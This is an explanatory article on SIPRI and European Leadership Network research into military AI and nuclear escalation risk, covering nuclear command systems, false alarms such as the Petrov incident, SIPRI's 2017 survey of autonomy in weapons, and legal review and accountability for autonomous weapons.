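# SIPRI and European Leadership Network studies of AI and nuclear risk

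## The two institutes and the nuclear terms they use

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the European Leadership Network (ELN) are European research organisations that study, among other things, how artificial intelligence could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Together they have produced much of the public research on the subject. It includes the popular image of a computer that launches missiles, but also software that searches satellite data for signs of an attack, programs that advise commanders, drones that might find an enemy's missile submarines, and the fear that any of these can cause among a rival's leaders.

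All nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer note in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Governments publish little about where these two efforts overlap, so outside researchers have to rely on official statements, technical literature and conversations with people who have worked in the system. The two institutes draw mainly on different parts of that material.

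### A data institute and a network

The Swedish Parliament decided to establish SIPRI in 1966. The institute works from open sources and is best known for its databases of arms transfers, military spending and peace operations, which ministries and newspapers treat as standard references. According to SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2024*, its military spending figures drew 6,500 media reports within five days of their release. The institute had an average of 76 employees that year and a research staff of 49. Its work on AI is part of a programme on emerging technologies that also covers space, cyber, quantum technology and biotechnology, according to its *Emerging military and security technologies* page.

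SIPRI's AI reports follow some of the same practices as its data work on arms exports, although nobody can count the algorithms in a command post the way SIPRI counts exported tanks. The reports go country by country where possible and cite public documents that readers can check.

The ELN was founded in 2011, inspired by Barack Obama's 2009 speech in Prague on nuclear disarmament. Its founders believed that a network of experienced public figures could make as much difference as a national government. It is a charity with staff in London and Berlin, and its main asset is its membership, which its *About* page puts at more than 450 past, present and future European leaders from politics, the military, diplomacy and business. It also has smaller groups, listed on its *Our Network Structure* page. One brings together more than 30 young Europeans who work on existential risks, and an affiliated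 leadership group includes senior Russians and Americans. The ELN had an income of £1.27 million in the year to 28 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *European Leadership Network* entry.

The ELN gathers evidence mainly by convening experts. For its study of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, it held confidential dialogues among experts from those states. Closed meetings can bring out things that an official would never write down, but outsiders cannot check who said what or how many of those present agreed. SIPRI puts less emphasis on meetings, though it has also run workshops in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo and New York, and the ELN commissioned surveys of published literature to prepare its dialogues.

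### Who paid for the work

SIPRI's income in 2024 was SEK 104.5 million, including a core grant of SEK 28.4 million from the Swedish government. Most of the rest was project money: SEK 22.4 million from other governments, SEK 19.0 million from Swedish agencies, SEK 7.8 million from private research foundations and smaller sums from the United Nations and the European Union. Strategic funding from the Swedish foreign ministry fell from SEK 32.5 million in 2022 to SEK 15 million in 2024. Over the same period, SIPRI increased its grant applications from 56 to 114.

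The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, paid for the two-year SIPRI project that ended with *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, and also supported the 2025 paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer. The German Federal Foreign Office funded SIPRI's later work on governance, which Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) wrote up in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

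The European Leadership Network (ELN) has some of the same funders. Its *Nuclear and New Technologies* project, which began in 2020, received money from the German Federal Foreign Office, the Carnegie Corporation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance supported the study of the five powers, which Saltini (2023) published as *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. According to the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* page, a newer ELN project with two American partners responds to a Carnegie call for ways to reduce nuclear risks from new technology.

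The European Union's role is less clear. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, which SIPRI lists among its research areas, published a compendium on AI and disarmament in January 2025, and SEK 5.9 million of SIPRI's 2024 income came from the EU. Neither fact shows that the EU funded a particular SIPRI study of AI and nuclear weapons. Two of the identified funders are foreign ministries with their own policies on the subject, so funding or access could have shaped the results.

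### How a nuclear decision runs

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send out orders. Su and colleagues point out that in American usage the term covers everything from situational awareness to the management of forces, while in China it refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. The simplified sequence below follows American and Soviet practice, about which the most information is public.

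Early-warning satellites watch for launches, radars track objects in flight, and computers turn the signals into a picture on an officer's screen. Software has done this work for decades. Boulanin and colleagues recount that both superpowers saw a use for automation here in the 1960s, because faster processing of radar data left more time for decision-makers, who had between minutes and a few hours.

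Officers then assess whether the warning is real by comparing one sensor with another, checking the raw data behind the display and asking whether an attack makes sense at that moment. Crews may already be going on alert while the officers confer.

If the warning holds up, military advisers brief whoever has the authority to order nuclear use and lay out the options. Computers also help prepare those options, and have long been used in missile targeting and in planning the in-flight refuelling of bombers. Newer decision-support systems would be used at this stage and in the assessment before it. They gather and analyse information, or recommend actions, but a commander still decides.

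Humans have kept the authority to order a launch, with narrow exceptions. Missile defences generally have a mode in which leaders authorise interception in advance, for attacks that leave humans no time to respond. The better-known exception is Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union deployed it in 1985 in case a first strike killed the entire leadership. The system checked whether someone had switched it on, whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and whether the link to the General Staff had been lost. If all three conditions were met, it passed the authority to launch to the crew of a deep bunker. The United States built no equivalent because it feared that a malfunction could cause a catastrophe.

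After a leader gives the launch order, software helps plan how to transmit it to the forces. Both superpowers also built rockets that could broadcast a pre-recorded launch order if the normal links failed. Once launched, a ballistic missile sets its trajectory and finds its target without human control.

Much of this machinery is deliberately kept old because engineers fear that new components will bring new faults. In 2016 the US armed forces still used 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations, and they reportedly moved to solid-state storage only in 2019.

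### Rules, learning and autonomy

The Cold War software in this chain is mostly rule-based, meaning a programmer has specified in advance what the machine will do in each case. Perimetr's if–then formula is a clear example. Saltini describes such programs as strong where inputs and outcomes are predictable and less reliable in complex, uncertain situations. Their great advantage in a nuclear setting is that an engineer can read the rules and trace a mistake to its source.

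In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give the system a large number of examples, and it finds statistical relationships in them and applies those relationships to new data. To build a program that spots mobile missile launchers, for example, they can supply labelled pictures instead of describing a launcher in code. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses many layers of artificial neurons, which are simple calculating units loosely modelled on brain cells. Large language models are deep learning systems. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict the next fragment, and this training enables them to write and analyse.

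The drawback is that these systems are opaque. An engineer can see a system's inputs and outputs but has great trouble reconstructing how it got from one to the other, which is why the literature speaks of a "black box". It is therefore hard to know in advance how the system will treat a case unlike those in its training data. This is a problem for nuclear warning because there have been so few nuclear crises to train on, a concern that Su and colleagues find widely shared.

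Autonomy does not depend on which kind of programming a machine uses. Boulanin and colleagues define it as the ability of a machine to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. A cold war missile in flight is autonomous in this sense. A deep-learning program that labels satellite photographs for an analyst takes no action in the world, though it may have learned everything it does. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and its software may be of either kind.

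The distinction between rule-based automation and deep learning matters when a government says it has had "AI" in its nuclear forces for decades. The claim is true of rule-based automation, but Saltini warns against using such systems as a guide to deep learning because the techniques have so little in common.

### Stability and escalation

Both institutes judge new technology largely by its effect on strategic stability. Boulanin and colleagues define this as a situation in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). Chernavskikh and Palayer use a narrower definition that covers only the incentive to strike first. Under the wider definition, a technology can reduce stability without making war more likely if it prompts a rival to build more missiles.

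Stability in either sense depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. During the cold war the superpowers protected theirs with hardened silos, mobile launchers and submarines. As long as each side was sure it could retaliate, neither had anything to gain from striking first. A counterforce attack is meant to remove that assurance by striking the adversary's weapons and military assets, including its nuclear forces, instead of its cities.

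A state that doubts whether its forces would survive an attack can respond in several ways. One is launch on warning, a posture in which its leaders may fire when sensors detect an attack, before the incoming missiles land. The retaliatory force no longer has to survive the attack, but the country now depends on the warning being right, with only minutes to check it. Doubt alone can lead a state to adopt this posture. Boulanin and colleagues stress that a rival's investment in AI could unsettle a nuclear-armed state before the technology is complete, let alone deployed.

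A warning system gives a false positive when it raises an alarm and nothing is coming, and a false negative when it misses a real attack. Making a sensor more sensitive to avoid false negatives generally produces more false positives. Su and colleagues observe that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may drive states to automate further.

The research classifies routes to nuclear use by what the escalating state intended. In the scheme Chernavskikh and Palayer adopt, escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for example to stop a conventional offensive that is about to defeat it. Escalation is inadvertent when a state does not foresee that its action will cause it, usually because the action crosses a threshold its rival had set. Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, missiles or command systems, and this entanglement makes inadvertent escalation more likely.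 American early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so a state that disables one to win a conventional battle may look as if it is preparing a nuclear strike.

Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised acts, including technical failures. A leader's retaliation against an attack that never happened fits best in this category because it stems from a mistaken belief, though the fit is imperfect because the order itself is intentional.

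### The Petrov false alarm

The standard example of such a near-accident occurred on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a command centre outside Moscow that supervised Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system. At about half past midnight, the display showed five missiles approaching from the United States. The alert carried the system's highest confidence level. Nazir and Imtiaz note in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that protocol called for an immediate report up the chain of command.

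Petrov and his team checked the alarm against their other intelligence but could not establish whether it was false. He reported it as false anyway, because he knew the technical limits of Oko and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was right, as the satellite had misidentified what it detected.

Writers on nuclear risk cite the Petrov episode to argue for a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot carry out a given action until a person approves it. States disagree about which actions should require approval. The episode shows that a person can stop a machine's error from going further, but it is much weaker support for trusting human judgement in general. Petrov had no conclusive evidence, and he relied on an assumption about how Americans would plan a war. An attacker who wanted to cripple Soviet command before a larger salvo might have started with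 a handful of missiles, and by the same reasoning Petrov would then have dismissed a real warning.

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world also assumes that a strike would have followed if he had acted differently. He supervised a warning system and had no authority to launch. His superiors would have had to believe the alarm and then order a strike, and nobody knows whether they would have done either.

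Boulanin and colleagues describe two American false alarms alongside the Soviet one. On 9 November 1979, computers at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet strike because software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display. On 3 June 1980, a failed chip produced phantom missiles whose number kept changing. Both times officers met, examined the raw data and found no attack. They relied on independent evidence and a procedure for consulting it, rather than on instinct. Even with people in the loop, intercontinental missile crews received a warning in 1979 and bomber crews went on alert in 1980.

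Petrov was also sceptical because he knew how crude Oko was. An officer using a system that has a long record of being right, and that even its engineers cannot fully explain, has less reason to doubt it and fewer ways to check whether it is wrong. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny "automation bias". Requiring a person to approve the output does not by itself remove this bias.

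## SIPRI's 2017 survey of autonomy in weapons

Before SIPRI turned to nuclear risk, it spent a year surveying autonomy in existing weapons. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports the results. It describes the technology of 2017, and the war in Ukraine has since made several of its findings out of date.

Diplomats had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. By 2017, nineteen states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a pre-emptive ban. Most other governments at the talks said they were still trying to understand the technology. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the SIPRI study, which was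 meant to help those governments. SIPRI launched the study in Geneva while the treaty's new expert group was meeting there.

### How the researchers built the dataset

The researchers looked for military systems with some autonomous function that were in service or under development in twelve countries: the ten largest arms producers, plus Sweden and China. They used industry guides, press releases, company websites, newspapers, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system but often could not, so they graded the reliability of each entry with a colour code. For every system they recorded its type, purpose, maker, users, stage of development and autonomous capabilities.

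In April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. It includes unarmed systems partly because an army could arm them later. More than half of the 381 systems (221) were aircraft. Developers had finished work on 225 systems and were still working on 131.

Boulanin and Verbruggen left out most guided munitions, including cruise missiles and torpedoes, because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. Their count therefore excludes nuclear-armed cruise missiles.

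### Autonomy by function

Experts had been defining autonomy in different ways. Some classified weapons by whether a person was in the loop, could only supervise and stop an action ("on the loop"), or could not intervene at all ("out of the loop"). Others classified them by how sophisticated the machine's decisions were. The United Kingdom took the second approach and reserved the term "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent", a test that probably no weapon in the survey would pass. The American definition requires only that a weapon select and attack targets unaided, so it includes guns that navies have used for decades.

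SIPRI took the third approach and asked which tasks a system performs by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen argued that describing a whole weapon as autonomous is imprecise, because a drone may navigate by itself while a person controls every shot, and because the division of labour can change during a mission. Navigation also raises far fewer legal and ethical problems than targeting. They sorted the autonomous functions they found into five areas. One system can appear in several rows of the table.

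| Function | Systems | What they could do in 2017 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Follow a signal or a route, take off and land | Mostly followed waypoints that an operator had entered; ground vehicles relied on maps made in advance |
| Targeting | 154 | Find, track and rank targets, and in some cases attack them | Recognised only target types that people had specified beforehand |
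| Intelligence | 56 | Detect explosives, intruders or gunfire; map terrain; assess threats | Could not work out what a person intended |
| Interoperability | 55 | Share sensor data, move in formation | Swarms existed only in tests and demonstrations |
| Health management | 42 | Recharge or refuel, detect faults | Detected only basic faults; no self-repair |

The Harop, an Israeli loitering weapon, shows what the scheme adds. It is a drone with a built-in warhead that can circle an area for up to six hours and then dive onto a target. Its mobility is autonomous only in that it flies to an area using coordinates or a route that people have chosen.

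The Harop's targeting depends on the mission. When it is sent against air defences, a sensor picks up radar emissions, the software compares them with its instructions, and the weapon attacks without anyone approving the strike. Against armoured vehicles, it uses cameras and infrared sensors, and an operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when its Harops hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention no autonomy in the other three areas when they describe the Harop.

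So the same aircraft falls into one category or another depending on a setting. Even in the radar mode, people choose the area, the time and the type of target, but they do so before launch.

The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles, has by comparison no autonomous mobility, since it is bolted to a deck, but it can run the whole targeting sequence from detection to firing. The two weapons can't sensibly be ranked on a single scale of autonomy.

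Later citations of the survey did not always keep this distinction. In a briefing, UNA-UK (2018), a British association that supports the United Nations, wrote that the survey had identified "at least 381 autonomous systems", although it added that most of the armed ones were remote-controlled drones.

### Weapons that could already attack unaided

Of the 154 systems with autonomous targeting, 50 only helped a human operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 24 were reconnaissance systems, all but one known to be unarmed. For 31 more, mostly air defences, it was unclear from public sources whether they could fire on their own. The remaining 49 could engage a target without a person's direct involvement.

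The lists in the appendix also add up to 49: 19 air defence systems, 17 active protection systems for vehicles, 9 loitering weapons, 3 robotic sentry guns and Taranis, a British experimental combat aircraft. Not all of these were in service. Governments had already cancelled five of the loitering weapons, and armies were using only seven of the active protection systems. The total may also be slightly too high, because the text describes two of the three sentry guns as able only to alert an operator, who then takes over.

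Air defence was by far the most widespread use. At least 89 countries had systems with an automatic mode, a technology that dates back to the Second World War. The Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun, uses radar data to calculate whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. It engages only objects that meet all three conditions, and a supervisor can stop it. Longer-range systems such as the American Patriot also have a mode in which an operator must approve each launch.

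Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at a tank. They must react too quickly for a human to approve each shot, though the crew can switch the system off. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can intercept a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that needs half a millisecond can intercept a missile fired from 10 metres.

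The sentry guns were the only weapons in the survey that used recognition software to target people. South Korea's Super aEgis II could detect a person at 3 kilometres in daylight, and its maker designed it to fire without approval. Prospective buyers worried that the gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company added a mode that requires a password and a manual command, and told the BBC that every customer used that mode.

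Loitering weapons were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets on their own. Four were operational, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. Their fully autonomous mode seems to have been reserved for attacks on air defences. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany had started similar projects but dropped them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

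The British Dual-Mode Brimstone guided missile belongs with them, although it is not included in the dataset's count. Operators give the missile an area to search for armoured vehicles instead of a specific target.

Target recognition limited all these weapons. The software dates from the 1970s and compares sensor data with stored signatures, such as a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed, or a submarine's sound. It worked on large, distinct objects in clear surroundings, but made many more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background. It could not detect civilians near the target, which matters in judging whether an attack is legal. Progress was slow because developers lacked training data, much of which was classified, and because machine learning was still too unpredictable for use outside research.

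Boulanin and Verbruggen did not treat human supervision as a complete safeguard. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed it was a fighter descending towards them. This was the reverse of the Petrov case, because the system was right and the people disregarded its data.

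### What open sources cannot show

About 40 per cent of the entries in the dataset have some autonomous targeting, but the dataset's proportions are not a reliable guide to the world's arsenals, because the researchers chose what to look for and counted models rather than individual weapons. An air defence gun used by 35 countries and a prototype used by none each count as one entry.

Manufacturers supplied much of the evidence, and they have reasons to exaggerate some capabilities and omit others. Boulanin and Verbruggen suspected that they had undercounted health management because sales brochures rarely mention it. They also had almost no information on how weapons rank targets, since those rules are usually classified.

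The largest gap is between what a weapon can do and how soldiers use it. Watts and Bode faced the same problem when compiling a catalogue of these weapons in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions*. They found the public information vague and sometimes contradictory, and they caution that it does not reveal the rules of engagement under which forces operate the weapons. Two armies with identical Harops may exercise very different degrees of control over them, and a software update can change that control without visibly altering the weapon.

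### What has changed since 2017

More countries now make such weapons. American, Israeli, South Korean and western European companies once led the field, but by 2022, when Stop Killer Robots published *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, producers in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had become more prominent.

The bigger change has come in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots, giving both sides a reason to build targeting into the drones. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a *New Scientist* article on a Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the drones lost contact with their operators on entering an assigned area, then searched for targets and attacked them on their own. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian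 soldiers there. Because the link was down, this is only indirect evidence of what the drones did. Ukraine has not adopted the technique widely.

The evidence about Russia comes from drone wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that the investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running AI, with unencrypted object-recognition software. The investigators work for a party to the war, but a recovered computer with readable code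 is better evidence than a sales brochure because it shows what the drone was equipped to recognise. It is harder to establish whether the software chose the petrol station that day.

If the investigators are right, autonomous attack is no longer limited to radar targets or to a few expensive Israeli models. The shortage of training data has eased too. Сизов also reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI.

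Boulanin and Verbruggen thought machine learning was unlikely to reach deployed weapons in the near future unless engineers found a way to verify it. Armed forces seem to have deployed it without waiting for a solution. The two researchers correctly expected small, cheap platforms to lead the adoption of autonomy.

AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet completely replace the operator, according to *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether.

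### From conventional weapons to nuclear risk

SIPRI wrote the 2017 survey for talks on conventional arms, but the survey also influenced the later nuclear studies, most visibly through its lead researcher and its definition of autonomy. Boulanin, who now directs SIPRI's programme on the governance of AI, led the 2017 project and was first author of the 2020 report on nuclear risk. That report defines autonomy in almost the same words as the survey. Researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research had already been recommending the survey's functional approach for several years.

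Boulanin and Verbruggen urged diplomats to look beyond targeting to intelligence processing and swarms, and to study machine learning above all. This broader scope suited the nuclear question well because most of the software in a nuclear command chain does not fire weapons. A debate limited to weapons that attack by themselves would have missed early warning and decision support.

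## SIPRI on legal review, responsibility and bias in military AI

After the 2017 survey, SIPRI's researchers studied how a government can legally approve a weapon whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, and who is responsible for the harm if that weapon attacks the wrong people. The rules come from international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war.

Three principles of international humanitarian law matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

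### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". SIPRI's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017) came out of a conference on how AI and robotics, cyber technologies and human enhancement complicate this duty.

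Reviewers ask, among other things, whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers either cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects.

Whether an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate depends partly on how precisely its software defines a target and how predictably the weapon behaves. The law sets no figures for either. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and whether reviewers should compare it with a human. They doubt that anyone can answer these questions in the abstract.

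Systems that learn make legal review even harder. A low failure rate is of limited value if nobody can predict what the rare failures will look like. Some designs would also keep adapting their choice of targets after activation, so the weapon that reviewers approve may behave differently in use.

Updates raise a similar difficulty. If engineers retrain a drone's software on new footage to recognise tanks in snow, the update may also change how the drone classifies lorries, which the original reviewers had checked. Bo and colleagues found some agreement that a state should repeat the review when a modification affects how the law applies, but no agreement on how to recognise such a modification. Software that keeps learning might need continuous review.

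Weather and the presence of civilians both affect what a weapon does, and engineers cannot foresee its behaviour in every situation. Testing cannot solve this problem, because simulations reproduce complex surroundings poorly.

The duty is also weak. It binds only the parties to the protocol, although the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has recognised that reviews are important for everyone. There are few if any agreed standards for carrying out a review, and no system for monitoring whether states conduct them. A government that finds its own weapon illegal does not have to publish the finding.

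### Three kinds of control

The legal review of a weapon takes place before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular attack. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) therefore asked what people must still control when they use the weapon, in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. SIPRI wrote the report with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. It followed a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air.

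An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. After activation, enemy troops may leave a house, which then stops being a military objective, or civilians may move close to a tank. The software also works with technical indicators, but nobody can quantify "excessive" harm.

Some participants thought that better technology could eventually overcome these problems and reduce the need for human control. Others believed that the law requires human judgement however good the machine becomes. Both camps accepted that users need at least the following controls:

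- **The weapon's parameters.** People restrict the types of target, the area and duration of the operation and the size of the effects. They can also build in a mechanism that shuts the weapon down if it leaves its area.
- **The environment.** People use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians away with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- **Human supervision.** Someone watches the weapon at work and has the time and the means to veto an attack or switch the weapon off.

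Boulanin and colleagues concluded that users would need to combine these controls in proportions that depend on the situation. If an enemy can jam the link to a drone, supervision may fail, so its users need a narrower target profile and a reliable shutdown mechanism. A weapon aimed at people needs closer supervision than one aimed at missiles, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment and so gain protection from attack.

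The history of landmines shows the risk of relying only on controls over the area where a weapon is used. Armies fenced minefields and put up signs, but this did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The ICRC (2022) has since called for similar international limits on the autonomous weapons that states do not ban outright. These include limits on targets, duration and area, as well as effective supervision.

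### The Patriot as a test

The Patriot air defence system shows how the three controls work together. Its typical targets, incoming missiles, are military by nature and remain so in flight. Crews can use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft away while the system is active, and supervisors can intervene.

Patriots were involved in two friendly fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Boulanin and colleagues attribute them to what engineers call an out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has been watching a machine run by itself cannot understand the situation again in time to act. A commander described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

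The target profile had evidently not ruled out friendly forces. An exclusion zone can in principle keep out friendly forces as well as civilians, but this is difficult when those forces are fighting in the same airspace. The people supervising the system therefore had to catch the error, and they had only moments to do it. Nuclear warning crews wait even longer before they have to make such a quick decision, and the decision is more serious.

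More staff would help with part of the problem. The report borrows a formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of people needed, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and twenty such drones would need 41. Few armed forces would assign that many people to a large swarm.

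Adding people does not help when an attack, such as an incoming missile, is too fast for human judgement. In these cases, the report recommends stricter limits on the weapon and the environment it is used in, along with continuous training so that operators learn when to distrust the system.

### What the law requires before someone is responsible

States in the UN expert group agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to a machine, but they did not work out how people would be held to account in practice. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) was meant to help governments form a view on what the law already requires of the people who develop and use these weapons. Bo and colleagues then examined what happens after a violation, drawing on interviews and an online workshop with government representatives and legal scholars. They compared two legal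 routes, which can both apply to the same attack.

| | State responsibility | Individual criminal liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The state | A person who commits, orders or assists a war crime, or a commander who fails to prevent one |
| Conduct | A breach of any rule that binds the state, during development or use | A serious violation that counts as a war crime, such as directing an attack at civilians |
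| State of mind | No general requirement of fault, though a particular rule may contain one | Usually intent, or knowledge that civilian harm will be excessive |
| Failure to act | Can count as a breach | Can make a commander liable; lawyers dispute whether it can amount to committing the crime |
| Consequence | The state must end the breach and make reparation | A national or international court can try the person |

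State responsibility is broader, covering a failure to carry out a required legal review, for instance, as well as an unlawful strike. It can also cover a private company's conduct if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a contractor working on a state project builds a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, the state is responsible for the breach.

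It is less clear when an error, such as a weapon mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle, becomes a breach. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland has argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the harm they cause, even when those acts result from a malfunction.

The wording of the rules can support both positions. Additional Protocol I says civilians must not be "the object of attack", which some lawyers take to mean deliberate attacks only. Proportionality also depends on the harm the attacker expected. A state that wrongly expected no harm may have breached neither rule, although it may still have failed to take proper precautions.

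States also rarely pursue one another over failures such as poor training or a missing legal review unless these lead to an unlawful attack, because otherwise there is usually no injured state to complain.

### Why fault is hard to prove

Criminal liability requires more, because a prosecutor has to find someone whose own conduct and state of mind meet the definition of a crime. In the bus example, a contractor's engineers may have written the target profile two years before the attack, without knowing where the weapon would be used. Officials then accepted the test results, a commander chose the area and the time, and an operator activated the weapon without knowing how the engineers had defined an armoured vehicle.

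Carelessness will often not be enough to establish a war crime. Bo and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, can satisfy the mental requirement. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, though it may help to show intent. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, defines a separate crime covering every kind of indiscriminate attack.

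The two treaties also differ on what a prosecutor must prove. Under the protocol, an unlawful attack on civilians is a war crime only if it causes death or injury, so a prosecutor has to link the attack to that result. Opaque software can make that link harder to establish. The Rome Statute requires only that the person intentionally directed an attack at civilians.

The doctrine of command responsibility does not fully solve the problem. It makes leaders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but a machine cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would still need to identify a human subordinate who did.

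Autonomous weapons could make some investigations easier because a digital log may record who set the target profile, who changed it and who activated the weapon. Whether the log helps would depend on what the developers chose to record and whether investigators could interpret it.

Bo and colleagues recommended that states spell out what each person in the chain must know and do, and share how they investigate harmful incidents. In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) also argued that regulators could learn from how international law already assigns responsibility. SIPRI's researchers have since given more attention to the companies in the chain. In October 2026, SIPRI held an event at the United Nations on how the military AI industry could promote compliance with the law (SIPRI, 2026).

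### The case against an accountability gap

Some lawyers and government representatives deny that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility. Some of them argue that the commander who decides to use the weapon takes responsibility for all the legal judgements involved, as with any other weapon. Henderson, Keane and Liddy, whom Bo and colleagues cite, add that allowing a weapon to override the normal authorisation process would go against current practice in modern armed forces. On this view, the command structure remains even though a new weapon may create new jobs.

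The American position on accidents supports the same conclusion. Not every civilian death violates the law of war. If a weapon malfunctions despite proper care, the law is designed so that no one is guilty, just as if a conventional missile had gone astray.

This answer works well when a commander sends a weapon into a crowded town knowing that it cannot tell buses from armoured vehicles. Existing criminal law has a fair chance of holding that commander responsible. The answer is less satisfactory when a commander reasonably relies on a review and a manual that turn out to be wrong. That commander lacks a guilty mind, and the people whose mistakes caused the attack may have been careless without committing a war crime.

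State responsibility could cover such cases because it does not require convicting an individual. How well it covers them depends on whether governments accept a view of malfunctions closer to the Swiss one. The gap is therefore mainly in criminal punishment, and it widens if states treat most software failures as accidents.

### Bias in targeting software

Software can also make the same kind of mistake repeatedly about the same people, a problem SIPRI's researchers studied in 2024 and 2025. Bias here means that a system's performance is systematically skewed, so that it treats some groups differently without good reason. It is distinct from automation bias, which is a tendency in the person using the machine.

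Bias can enter through the training data. If analysts have labelled most adult men near past targets as fighters, a program that learns from those labels will tend to do the same. If most of the images come from one region, the program may misread clothing or everyday behaviour in another.

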